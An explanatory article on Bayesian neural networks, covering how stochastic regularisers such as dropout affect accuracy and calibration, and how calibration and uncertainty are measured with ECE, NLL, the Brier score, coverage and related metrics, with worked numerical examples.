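# Accuracy and Calibrated Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks: What Stochastic Regularisers Do to Each

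## Bayesian neural networks and the noise added to them

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, whereas an ordinary network has one fixed value for each weight. It predicts by averaging over many settings of the weights that are plausible given the training data. This averaging is meant to produce accurate predictions and calibrated probabilities, meaning probabilities that match how often the predicted outcomes occur. To save computation, engineers often do the averaging by adding random noise to the network, but the amount of noise that works best for accuracy may not work best for calibration.

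### Accuracy and calibration in an ordinary classifier

An ordinary classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and computes a score z for each class. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p(class c) = exp(z_c) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The network predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is the confidence. Accuracy is the share of inputs for which the prediction is correct, so it depends only on which class ranks first. Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so it depends on the values of those probabilities.

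Suppose a network gives a photograph scores of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Tripling every score changes the probabilities to 0.95, 0.05 and 0.002. Cat ranks first either way, so accuracy does not change. But if 67% of such photographs show a cat, a confidence of 0.67 is right and 0.95 is far too high.

Conversely, a well-calibrated model can be inaccurate. In a collection where 60% of the photographs show cats, a program that ignores the photograph and always answers "cat" with 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated but wrong 40% of the time. Researchers therefore report both accuracy and a calibration measure, such as the expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions with similar confidence).

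Ordinary neural networks tend to be overconfident. Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, describes softmax outputs as uncalibrated scores that are often wrongly high on inputs unlike the training data. One response is to average predictions over possible weights.

### The predictive distribution

Standard training ends with a single setting of the weights, w. Many other settings would fit the same data about as well, and they can disagree about new inputs. The Bayesian treatment keeps them all, each with its own probability. It starts from a prior p(w), the distribution over weights before the network has met any data, for which a common choice is a Gaussian centred on zero. The likelihood p(D|w) is the probability that a network with weights w gives to the training data D. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution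 over weights after the training data have come in:

p(w|D) = p(D|w) p(w) / p(D)

For a new input x, the predictive distribution over the output y is then

p(y|x,D) = ∫ p(y|x,w) p(w|D) dw

In words: take every possible setting of the weights, find the probability that it gives to y, multiply by the posterior probability of that setting, and add everything up. Nobody can do this exactly for a network of useful size, because w may have millions of components and p(D) is itself an integral over all of them. The usual way round is a Monte Carlo estimate, which replaces the integral with an average over S random draws w₁, …, w_S from the posterior or from an approximation to it:

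p(y|x,D) ≈ (1/S) Σₛ p(y|x,wₛ)

Each draw is a complete network. The input passes through all S networks, and the estimate averages their output probabilities, not their weights. If three sampled networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40, the estimate is 0.75. Confidence stays high where the networks agree and drops where they disagree, so averaging can reduce overconfidence.

The random error of the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√S, where S is the number of networks drawn, but drawing more networks does not reduce the error from a poor approximation to the posterior. Bayes' rule guarantees calibrated probabilities only if the prior and the model correctly describe how the data arose and the posterior is exact. Neural networks rarely meet these conditions, so calibration has to be measured in each case.

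### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) gives the example of a coin that a stranger has just handed over. After a handful of flips, its new owner still does not know whether it is fair or slightly biased. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data, and a thousand flips would remove most of it. The next flip would still be just as random, and more data would not reduce this aleatoric uncertainty.

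The same predicted probability can reflect either kind of uncertainty. A coin known to be fair has a 0.5 chance of heads. So does a coin that is equally likely to have two heads or two tails, although one flip would reveal which it has. A single network that outputs 0.5 cannot distinguish these cases, but a set of sampled networks can, because they all output 0.5 for the fair coin, while half output 1 and half output 0 for the other coin.

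The standard way to put numbers on the difference, which Klein sets out, uses entropy (H), a measure of spread that is largest when all outcomes are equally likely:

H(y|x,D) = E[H(y|x,w)] + I(y,w|x,D)

The left side is the total uncertainty of the predictive distribution. The term E[H(y|x,w)] is the average entropy of the individual networks and represents the aleatoric part. The mutual information I measures how far the networks disagree and represents the epistemic part. Klein warns that the split depends on the approximation used and that researchers still debate its interpretation. A more basic difficulty is that the same uncertainty can be aleatoric in one model and epistemic in another, since someone who knew the full physical state of the coin could predict the flip better than chance. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025)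 concludes that the distinction is clear only within a chosen model.

### Ways of approximating the posterior

Five methods are in common use for obtaining the networks that go into the average.

- Mean-field variational inference approximates the posterior by a distribution, usually Gaussian, in which the weights are independent, and training adjusts a mean and a variance for each weight until the fit is as close as possible. It scales well to large networks, but according to Klein it tends to underestimate the uncertainty in the posterior.
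- Monte Carlo dropout trains a network with dropout, which sets randomly chosen units to zero, and keeps dropout on at prediction time, so that the spread of the random passes serves as the uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, gave the method its theoretical basis by casting dropout training as approximate Bayesian inference.
- The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian around one trained solution, wide in directions where the loss is flat and narrow where it is steep. Engineers can add it after ordinary training, but it covers only the neighbourhood of that one solution.
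- Hamiltonian Monte Carlo simulates a particle that moves over the posterior as if over a landscape, with random pushes, and in the long run the places it visits are exact samples. The cost is so high that it mainly suits small networks, where it often serves as the reference for the other methods.
- A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately from different random starts, with their predictions averaged. It adds no noise at prediction time, and its variety comes from the different solutions that the separate runs reach.

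A method can predict more accurately than another and still have worse-calibrated uncertainty. Sheinkman and Wade (2025), in *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, trained small networks on 500 noisy points from a one-dimensional curve. The task was to predict a number (regression), so accuracy here means low error. The networks had one hidden layer of 20 to 2,000 units and one of two activation functions (the function each unit applies to its summed input). Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and mean-field variational inference both draw random weights at prediction time. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo had lower error in every combination of width and activation function. However, its uncertainty intervals for the underlying curve were too narrow, by a wider margin than those of mean-field variational inference.

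The finding contradicts the usual view of the two methods, but Sheinkman and Wade suggest that the simulated particle may not have explored the whole posterior. If so, the narrow intervals come from the sampling rather than the true posterior. Mean-field inference also failed with sigmoid activations and 1,000 or more units, where its predictions did not reflect the data and reverted to the prior.

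### Stochastic regularisers and where the noise enters

A network with many weights can overfit, meaning it fits the accidents of its training examples and then does badly on new ones. A stochastic regulariser is random noise that engineers add to weights, activations, inputs or labels during training to reduce overfitting. It is separate from the noise already in the data, such as a wrong label or a faulty sensor reading. Yarin Gal calls such methods "stochastic regularisation techniques", a phrase that recurs in *Uncertainty Quality*, a chapter of Gal's 2016 doctoral thesis.

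The four main placements, with an example of each, are:

| Where the noise enters | Example | What happens in a training step |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | DropConnect | Randomly chosen connections between units drop to zero |
| Activations, the outputs of units | Dropout | Randomly chosen units output zero |
| Inputs | Gaussian input noise | Every pixel or measurement shifts by a small random amount |
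| Labels | Label smoothing | The target for the correct class falls below 1 and the other classes share the difference |

*Navigating Noise* (Ferianc, Bohdal and colleagues, 2023) uses a longer list. The list includes adding noise to the gradients, which training uses to update the weights, as well as occasionally shrinking all the weights and randomly perturbing them. It also includes MixUp, which blends two inputs and likewise their labels, so it belongs in two rows of the table.

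Some of these categories overlap. Setting a unit's output to zero has the same effect on the next layer as zeroing all its outgoing weights, so dropout can be treated as a distribution over weights. Unlike the other methods, label smoothing usually involves no random draw and softens the target equally for every example. With ten classes and a smoothing strength of 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. Training the network towards 0.91 instead of 1 affects its confidence more directly than the other methods do.

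### Noise in training and noise at prediction

Training-time noise is on while the network is being trained and off when it predicts. The trained network has one fixed set of weights and always gives the same output for a given input, so the noise can affect calibration only through those weights. Ferianc and colleagues study only this kind of noise, and they point out that Bayesian networks, by contrast, keep it on during evaluation.

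Test-time noise stays on when the network predicts, and the prediction is an average over S random passes, rather than the output of a single pass. The noise therefore affects the predicted probabilities through this averaging as well as through training. Noise in weights, activations or inputs can be either training-time or test-time noise. Label noise can only be training-time noise, because the network has no labels when it predicts.

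Gal's thesis chapter shows the difference on one network with five hidden layers, trained with dropout on about 200 readings of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. Gal used the network to predict a value far beyond the last reading. With dropout off, it returned an unreasonable value with high confidence. With dropout on at test time, the average prediction was still unreasonable, but the predictions from individual passes spread widely around it, so the noise improved the uncertainty without improving the prediction. The plots used 1,000 passes, although ten were enough for a reasonable estimate.

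This demonstration used a single small dataset and no calibration score, and other results in the chapter limit what we can conclude from it. When Gal replaced the network's rectified linear units (which pass positive values and block negative ones) with tanh units, whose output is bounded, the spread no longer kept growing with distance from the data. On a second dataset, solar irradiance with missing segments, Monte Carlo dropout filled the gaps well but considerably underestimated the uncertainty.

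Klein later found a similar sensitivity to activation functions with a much more careful method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The experiment fitted a one-dimensional curve with gaps in the training data and changed only the activation function. Mean squared error was 0.0018 with sigmoid units and 0.0132 with sine units, about seven times as much. Even so, the sine network was slightly better at detecting the gaps. Its epistemic uncertainty was higher at a random point in a gap than at a random point among the data 99.8% of the time, compared with 98.2% for the sigmoid network.

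The dropout rate, which sets the strength of the noise, is a single number, and an engineer who tunes it for accuracy considers only which class ranks first. Ferianc and colleagues observe that generalisation, meaning performance on new data, often conflicts with calibration. Some noise raises accuracy, or robustness to altered inputs, but leaves the probabilities too high or too low. Other noise brings the probabilities closer to the observed frequencies but lowers accuracy, because it blurs differences between classes that the network needs to rank them correctly.

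## Measuring calibration and the quality of uncertainty

To see whether noise has helped or harmed a network's probabilities, researchers compare them with outcomes on test data held out from training. A test photograph either shows a cat or does not, and nobody can observe the probability the network should have assigned to it. Every measure of calibration therefore pools many predictions, and most of their weaknesses come from this pooling.

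### Perfect calibration and the reliability diagram

Let Ŷ be the class that a network predicts, P̂ its confidence and Y the true class. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

When a network is perfectly calibrated, exactly 80% of the predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 are correct. This definition concerns only the predicted class. A stricter one covers the probabilities of all classes, so that among all inputs that receive 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for fox, 70% are cats, 20% are dogs and 10% are foxes.

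Calibration matters because people act on probabilities. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives the example of someone who loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by going without one in the rain. If the forecasts are the true probabilities, this person does best to carry the umbrella whenever the forecast is 10% or more. This rule is also the best way to use any calibrated forecast, even one much less informative than the true probabilities. With a miscalibrated forecast, following the rule can lead to larger losses than necessary.

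To check calibration with a reliability diagram, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, for example from 0.8 to 0.9, and plot the share of correct predictions in each bin against the confidence. Perfect calibration gives a diagonal line, and points below it mean overconfidence. In 2017 Guo and colleagues drew these diagrams for two networks trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The points for a five-layer network of an older design lay close to the diagonal. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports that later architectures have only partly corrected this overconfidence. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap may come from very few predictions.

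### Expected calibration error

The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. With n predictions in bins B₁, …, B_M, it is

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ|/n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

where |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in a bin, acc(Bₘ) the share of them that are correct and conf(Bₘ) their average confidence. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes it as the calibration measure that scientific publications usually report.

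Suppose a network makes 100 predictions. It makes 60 with confidence 0.95, of which 51 are right, and 40 with confidence 0.65, of which 28 are right. The accuracies are 0.85 and 0.70, so the gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, and

ECE = 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08

The network is overconfident at 0.95 and underconfident at 0.65, but taking absolute values removes the direction of each error. Berta and colleagues propose reporting the two directions separately, which here gives 0.06 for overconfidence and 0.02 for underconfidence. This helps when comparing noise levels, because noise that lowers confidence everywhere reduces overconfidence and increases underconfidence.

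Gaps between confidence and accuracy can also arise by chance. If predictions at 0.65 had a 65% chance of being right, we would expect 26 correct answers out of 40, with a standard deviation of about 3, so 28 is unremarkable. At 0.95 we would expect 57 out of 60, with a standard deviation of about 1.7, so chance is an unlikely explanation for 51. The ECE of 0.08 therefore includes a gap at 0.65 that may be due to chance, as well as the almost certainly real gap at 0.95.

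Guo and colleagues suggest using the maximum calibration error when poor calibration in one region could do serious harm. This is the largest gap in any bin, 0.10 in this example, so it can depend entirely on one bin with few predictions.

Gopalan and Hu use the ECE to bound how much someone can lose by treating the predicted probabilities of a yes-or-no event as calibrated. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, the loss in the worst-case decision problem, compared with the best use of the same predictions, is between ECE² and 2 × ECE. For a true ECE of 0.08, that is between 0.0064 and 0.16. The range is wide because the ECE does not measure whether the gaps between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies occur where they would change a decision.

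### Defects of ECE

A model that always predicts the base rate (the overall frequency of the outcome) has an ECE of zero. Gopalan and Hu point out that an ideal predictor, which gives the true probability for every input, also has an ECE of zero, so ECE alone cannot distinguish the two. Noise strong enough to push every prediction towards the class frequencies could therefore lower the ECE while removing most of the information from the predictions.

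Errors of opposite sign can cancel within a bin. Suppose half of a network's predictions have confidence 0.82 and are right 90% of the time, while the other half have confidence 0.88 and are right 80% of the time. Each half is off by 0.08. But in a bin from 0.8 to 0.9, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.85, so the measured ECE is zero. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, warned that when a new method lowers the ECE, it can be hard to tell whether calibration has improved or more errors cancel.

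Narrower bins reduce cancellation but hold fewer predictions, so chance differences between confidence and accuracy add more to the ECE. In a bin of 100 predictions that each have an 80% chance of being right, the observed accuracy differs from 0.80 by about 0.03 on average. In a bin of ten, it differs by about 0.10. ECE adds up absolute gaps, so these differences do not cancel, and even a perfectly calibrated network gets a positive score on a finite test set.

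Berta and colleagues measured how often estimates of calibration error come out too high. They took the predictions of 176 real yes-or-no classifiers and drew new outcomes from known probabilities, so they could compute each classifier's true calibration error. The median true error was 0.012. Most of the estimators that use the same data to find miscalibration and to measure it, as ordinary binned ECE does, were too high in 69% to 98% of the trials. Differences of a few thousandths in calibration error between noise levels therefore mean little unless the test set is large and every network is evaluated by the same procedure.

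ECE can also jump when the predictions barely change. Gopalan and Hu take two equally common inputs, one with the outcome 0 and one with the outcome 1. A model that gives both a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. If it instead gives 0.499 to the first and 0.501 to the second, each probability identifies a single input, and the exact ECE rises from 0 to 0.499. Whether binned ECE shows this jump depends on the number of bins, which is arbitrary. With an odd number of equal-width bins, the two predictions share the middle bin and the measured error is nearly zero, but an even number puts a boundary at 0.5, which separates them and reveals the jump.

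Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, restate a proof that, without assumptions about the data, every estimator of a squared form of ECE has a large worst-case error, however many examples it uses. Estimates are reliable only if we assume that the gap between confidence and accuracy changes fairly smoothly with confidence, which they consider a mild assumption for standard classifiers.

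It is less clear how much these defects matter in practice. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues, 2024) compared binned ECE with a smoothed version on pre-trained image classifiers and found that the two stayed close. However, *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of bins can matter a great deal. It evaluated many checkpoints (saved stages of training) of a small image network on CIFAR-100, and the relation between ECE and predictive quality reversed when the number of bins changed from 5 to 2,000. Two thousand bins is an extreme choice for a test set of only 10,000 images, but the result shows that binning can determine which network looks better calibrated.

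### Other calibration measures

According to *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), the usual choice was 15 bins of equal width. Modern networks give most of their predictions a confidence near 1, so one or two of those bins contribute nearly all of the ECE. Equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of predictions, make the estimate less biased and the ranking of models more stable. They do not remove cancellation or the effect of chance.

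The number of bins still has to be chosen. ECE-sweep adds bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next, assuming that a fall is probably noise. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses it for all of its calibration measurements. Another option is to estimate how much chance contributes to the measured error and subtract it. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) shows that, for a squared calibration error with B bins, this correction makes the number of examples needed proportional to √B instead of B.

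Ordinary ECE ignores every predicted probability except the highest. Classwise versions include the rest by binning the probabilities for each class separately and averaging the resulting errors over the classes. These other probabilities can matter in practice, since a doctor may care about the second or third most likely disease. They also matter more when labels are noisy. When Nixon and colleagues increased the label noise, networks became less confident, the true label more often ranked second or third, and ECE became a worse guide to the overall calibration error.

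The two versions can show very different improvements from the same repair. In 2019 Nixon and colleagues applied histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed in its bin, to a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. ECE fell from 0.067 to 0.015, but a class-by-class version fell only from 0.224 to 0.181. Histogram binning uses nearly the same calculation as ECE, so ECE overstates the improvement.

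Smooth calibration error removes the sudden jumps. For a yes-or-no outcome y and a stated probability p, it is

smCE = max over w of |E[w(p) × (y − p)]|

where w is a weighting function with values between −1 and 1. Exact ECE has the same form but allows any w, including one that flips from −1 to 1 at p = 0.5. The smooth version only allows w to change as gradually as p itself, so the model with predictions of 0.499 and 0.501 gets an error close to zero.

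*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) defines the distance from calibration as the smallest average change in the predictions that would make a model perfectly calibrated. ECE is never below this distance but can be far above it. *L₂-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) gives bounds on the distance in terms of the smooth error, with a lower bound of smCE and an upper bound of 4√(2 × smCE). Kernel versions choose w from a different family of smooth functions, which makes the maximum easy to compute. Their values are harder to interpret than an ECE, which is an average gap in probability.

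Chatterjee and Barber also avoid bins. They sort the predictions by probability and multiply each prediction's error, y − p, by its neighbour's. Neighbours have almost the same probability, so if the model is off by g at that probability, both errors average about g. Their random parts are independent, so the product averages about g². The mean of these products estimates the squared calibration error without overestimating it on average.

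Berta and colleagues' method fits a correction to the predicted probabilities on part of the test data, then measures how much the correction helps on the rest. A poor correction makes the estimate of calibration error too low, so the method tends to underestimate, whereas binned ECE tends to overestimate. For binary classifiers, versions of the method overestimated in only 13% to 34% of trials. For classifiers with three or more classes, it recovered a median of about 72% of the true absolute error.

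### Negative log-likelihood and the Brier score

Two older scores judge each prediction against its own outcome and need no bins:

NLL = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ|xᵢ)

Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is computed from the probability that the model gave to the true answer, and training usually minimises it. The Brier score is the mean squared error of the probabilities. The formula here is for yes-or-no outcomes, where yᵢ is 1 or 0. With more classes, the score sums the squared differences over the classes. Lower values are better for both NLL and the Brier score.

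Both scores are proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability that he or she really believes. Suppose the forecaster believes that an event has probability q but states p. The expected Brier score is then

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

Only the last term depends on p, and it is smallest at p = q. The expected NLL is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), and setting its derivative to zero gives p = q again.

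ECE is not proper, which means a forecaster can sometimes expect a better score by misstating the probabilities. Lu and colleagues consider n events whose true probabilities are 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1. Forecasting these values spreads the events over all m bins, and the chance error in the ECE is of order √(m/n). Forecasting 0.5 every time puts all the events into one bin and reduces the chance error to order 1/√n, so this uninformative forecast can have a lower expected ECE. Lu and colleagues restore the incentive to be truthful by squaring the total error in each bin instead of taking its absolute value.

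The Brier score combines calibration with the ability to tell cases apart, and simple algebra separates them. Let group k contain a share wₖ of the predictions, all with probability pₖ, and let the event occur in a share oₖ of them and in a share ō of all cases. Then

Brier = Σₖ wₖ(pₖ − oₖ)² − Σₖ wₖ(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

The first term is the calibration error. The second is resolution, which measures how much actual outcomes differ between the groups. Higher resolution lowers the score. The third term is irreducible and depends only on how common the event is.

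In the example of 100 predictions, the event is a correct prediction, so ō is 0.79. The calibration term is 0.6 × 0.10² + 0.4 × 0.05² = 0.0070. Resolution is 0.6 × 0.06² + 0.4 × 0.09² = 0.0054, and the irreducible part is 0.79 × 0.21 = 0.1659. The Brier score is 0.0070 − 0.0054 + 0.1659 = 0.1675.

A constant confidence of 0.79 would score 0.1659, slightly better than the network, because the network loses more through poor calibration than it gains through resolution. Changing the network's confidences to 0.85 and 0.70 would reduce the calibration term to zero and the score to 0.1605.

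The irreducible part of the score is the same for every forecaster when the event is something like rain. When the event is that a network's prediction is correct, this part depends on the network's accuracy, so comparisons between networks should use the true classes as the events. The name "irreducible" can be misleading, because a model with enough resolution could bring the whole score close to zero if the inputs determined the outcomes. Gopalan and Hu note that a large squared error may mean that the outcomes are random or that their pattern is too complex for the model, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

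NLL splits in a similar way. Berta and colleagues cite a 2009 proof by Bröcker that every proper score is the sum of a calibration error and the uncertainty that would remain after perfect recalibration.

### Why NLL and ECE can disagree

Since NLL also depends on resolution, a model with a worse ECE can have a better NLL. On yes-or-no questions where each answer is true half the time, a model that always predicts 0.5 has an ECE of zero and an NLL of 0.69. A second model, which most users would prefer, picks the right answer 90% of the time but always with a confidence of 0.95, so its ECE is 0.05 and its NLL is 0.35.

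NLL is also more sensitive than ECE to rare, extreme mistakes. If one prediction in 1,000 gives the true class a probability of one in a million, that prediction alone adds 0.014 to the average NLL but can change the ECE by at most 0.001. Noise that prevents a few such mistakes can therefore clearly improve NLL while barely changing ECE.

NLL can also get worse while accuracy improves. In 2017, Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 with stochastic depth, a form of noise that randomly skips layers during training. Late in training, test error fell from 29% to 27% while test NLL got worse. Once a network classifies nearly all the training examples correctly, further training can lower the training NLL by raising the network's confidence, including on the kinds of input it gets wrong. The experiment does not show that the noise caused accuracy and NLL to diverge.

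NLL and calibration error can have different optima even when accuracy is held constant. Softmax temperature scaling changes confidence but not the predicted class, and Nixon and colleagues found that the temperature with the lowest calibration error was not the one with the lowest NLL. A single temperature cannot close every gap between confidence and accuracy, and the two measures weight the remaining gaps differently.

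### Coverage and width in regression

When a network predicts a number, such as a temperature, it can state its uncertainty as an interval from Lᵢ to Uᵢ. Yuan, Li and Kuruoglu (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification With Noise Injection in Neural Networks*, judge such intervals with two measures:

coverage = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[Lᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ Uᵢ]

mean width = (1/N) Σᵢ (Uᵢ − Lᵢ)

Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside their predicted intervals, and for calibrated 90% intervals it should be 90%. Coverage and interval width have to be judged together. A weather model that always predicts between −100 and 100 degrees has perfect coverage but is useless, and an interval of zero width almost never contains the true value. A fair way to compare models is to see which one gives the narrowest intervals while reaching the intended coverage.

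Yuan and colleagues trained small networks with noise in the weights or with dropout, kept the noise on at prediction time and averaged 500 passes. Their intervals extended three standard deviations of the passes either side of the average. With either method, changing the noise level to raise coverage also widened the intervals. Higher coverage after a change in noise is therefore a sign of better uncertainty estimates only if the intervals have not simply become wider.

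Intervals can also have the correct coverage overall but be wrong in particular regions, just as errors within a bin can cancel. In this experiment, the random scatter around the test curve grew with distance from zero. Intervals of constant width could therefore reach the right average coverage by containing nearly every point in the middle and missing many at the ends.

Whether an interval is well calibrated also depends on what it is meant to contain. The spread of the passes measures how much the sampled networks disagree about the curve. A new observation also has its own random scatter, so an interval for observations should normally be wider than an interval for the curve. The intervals that Sheinkman and Wade found too narrow were intervals for the curve.

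NLL can combine error and width in one number. For a Gaussian prediction with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the NLL of an observation y is

½ log(2πσ²) + (y − μ)²/(2σ²)

The first term grows as the prediction widens, and the second grows when the error is large compared with the stated width. On average, their sum is smallest when σ² equals the actual mean squared error. But this score assumes a Gaussian distribution, and a few observations far outside the predicted range can dominate it.

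### The number of random passes

With test-time noise, the measured calibration depends on the number of random passes S. Too few passes add scatter to the results and also make the network look systematically overconfident.

Take a yes-or-no question on which the answer is yes half the time. Half of the sampled networks give yes a probability of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.1, so the full average is 0.5, which is exactly right. With a finite number of passes, the expected results are:

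| Passes (S) | Average confidence | NLL | Estimated mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.20 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| No limit | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.37 |

Accuracy is 50% in every row, so the network seems badly overconfident with one pass and perfectly calibrated in the limit of many passes. A small sample often contains, by chance, more networks of one kind than of the other, and this imbalance determines the predicted class. The excess in the Brier score is exactly the variance of the passes divided by the number of passes, S.

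The example is extreme, but NLL, the Brier score and mutual information shift in the same direction in milder cases. Stronger noise makes the passes vary more, so it may need more passes than weak noise. A comparison of noise levels should therefore increase the number of passes, S, until the scores stop changing. Deep ensembles are different because the number of networks, often five, is part of the method, and each extra network needs its own training run.

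### Entropy, mutual information and uncertainty calibration error

Predictive entropy puts the uncertainty about one input into a single number. If p̄_c is the average probability of class c over the passes, the entropy is

H = −Σ_c p̄_c log p̄_c

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log C, when all C classes are equally likely. *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* (Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues, 2025) describes the common practice of sending a person every input whose entropy is above some threshold. Such thresholds can be stricter than they look. With two classes and logarithms to base 2, the maximum entropy is 1, but an entropy below 0.1 requires a confidence of almost 0.99.

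Subtracting the average entropy of the separate passes leaves the mutual information, the epistemic part:

I = H(p̄) − (1/S) Σₛ H(pₛ)

In the example in the table, the average prediction of 0.5 has an entropy of 0.69 and each network has an entropy of 0.33, which leaves a mutual information of 0.37 when calculated from the unrounded values. If every network had answered 0.5, the total entropy would be the same but the mutual information would be zero.

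ECE, NLL and the Brier score use only the averaged probabilities, so a network can do well on all three and still divide its uncertainty wrongly between the epistemic and aleatoric parts. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht et al., 2026) compares aleatoric uncertainty to a group of doctors who are all too unsure to make a diagnosis, and epistemic uncertainty to a group who make contradictory ones. The three metrics give both groups the same score if their averaged probabilities match.

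In 2020 Laves, Ihler and colleagues proposed a measure that compares entropy directly with errors. They used Monte Carlo dropout and divided the entropy by log C so that it runs from 0 to 1. The uncertainty calibration error (UCE) then bins predictions by this value:

UCE = Σₘ (|Bₘ|/n) × |err(Bₘ) − uncert(Bₘ)|

Here err(Bₘ) is the share of wrong predictions in a bin, and uncert(Bₘ) is the average normalised entropy of all predictions in that bin. A classwise version calculates the calibration error for each class and averages the results.

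Entropy is not an error rate, so UCE can be large even when a network is perfectly calibrated. A perfectly calibrated two-class network that always has a confidence of 0.9 is wrong 10% of the time and has an ECE of zero, but its normalised entropy is 0.47, which gives a UCE of 0.37. Laves and colleagues acknowledge that entropy does not generally match the error rate, but defend the measure on the ground that less uncertain predictions should be wrong less often. That argument supports testing whether entropy ranks errors correctly, rather than whether it equals their frequency. A fall in UCE does not by itself show that the probabilities have become better calibrated.

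### Ranking errors and detecting unfamiliar inputs

In selective prediction, a network answers only when its uncertainty is below a threshold and passes the remaining cases to a person or another system. This depends on how well the uncertainty ranks wrong answers above right ones. *Generalized Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) explains that measures of this ability combine the accuracy at every possible threshold. Researchers often plot the error rate among the answered cases against the share of cases answered, which is also called coverage but is unrelated to the coverage of an interval.

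In the example of 100 predictions, refusing the 40 cases with confidence 0.65 raises accuracy from 79% to 85%. Another common measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Here it is 0.61, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than chance.

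A well-calibrated network can still fail to rank its predictions by how likely they are to be wrong. If it gives every prediction a confidence of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for mistakes and correct answers. Gharoun and colleagues warn that the averaging in ECE can hide confident mistakes in this way, and recommend checking separately whether uncertainty is higher on wrong predictions.

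A network can also rank its predictions well but be poorly calibrated. Suppose a two-class network is right 90% of the time, with a confidence of 0.60 when it is right and 0.55 when it is wrong. Its ranking is perfect, but its ECE is 0.415. A monotone correction that preserves the order of the confidences could fix the ECE without changing the AUROC, but no such correction could fix the ranking of the network whose confidence is always 0.9.

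Researchers also test how well uncertainty separates ordinary test examples from unfamiliar inputs, such as photographs of objects that belong to none of the training classes. Calibration in the usual sense does not apply to these photographs, because none of the available answers is right. Mutual information is a natural score because the predictions of sampled networks should differ where the data do not constrain them, although the networks may also all give the same wrong answer.

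Results on familiar data are a poor guide to how a network's uncertainty behaves on unfamiliar data. In 2020, Laves and colleagues tested a dropout network on batches containing a growing share of unfamiliar images. Before recalibration, its average uncertainty hardly rose further once more than half of the images were unfamiliar. In 2026, Heiss and colleagues described how a deep ensemble can have the right average confidence over a validation set while being underconfident near the training data and overconfident far from them. A single adjustment to its overall confidence would improve calibration in one region and worsen it in the other.

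Different methods may also lead on different tests. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) describes a network whose random weights share a smaller set of underlying factors and are drawn afresh at prediction time. This network detected unfamiliar inputs substantially better than mean-field variational inference did, but deep ensembles could still have better likelihood on familiar data. The choice of test must therefore depend on the use: calibration where someone will act on the probabilities themselves, ranking where a person will review doubtful cases, and detection where unfamiliar inputs are likely.

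### Test likelihood and the quality of the posterior

A low NLL on test data shows that the averaged predictions are good, but the method may still approximate the posterior poorly, because very different distributions over weights can produce the same average.

For example, suppose we start with a uniform prior over a coin's probability of heads, and then three flips all come up heads. The exact posterior has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of about 0.16. A crude approximation might put all its probability on exactly 0.8. Both give heads a probability of 0.8 on the next flip, so they have the same NLL on every test set of single flips. But the crude approximation has no epistemic uncertainty, and no amount of new evidence would change its prediction.

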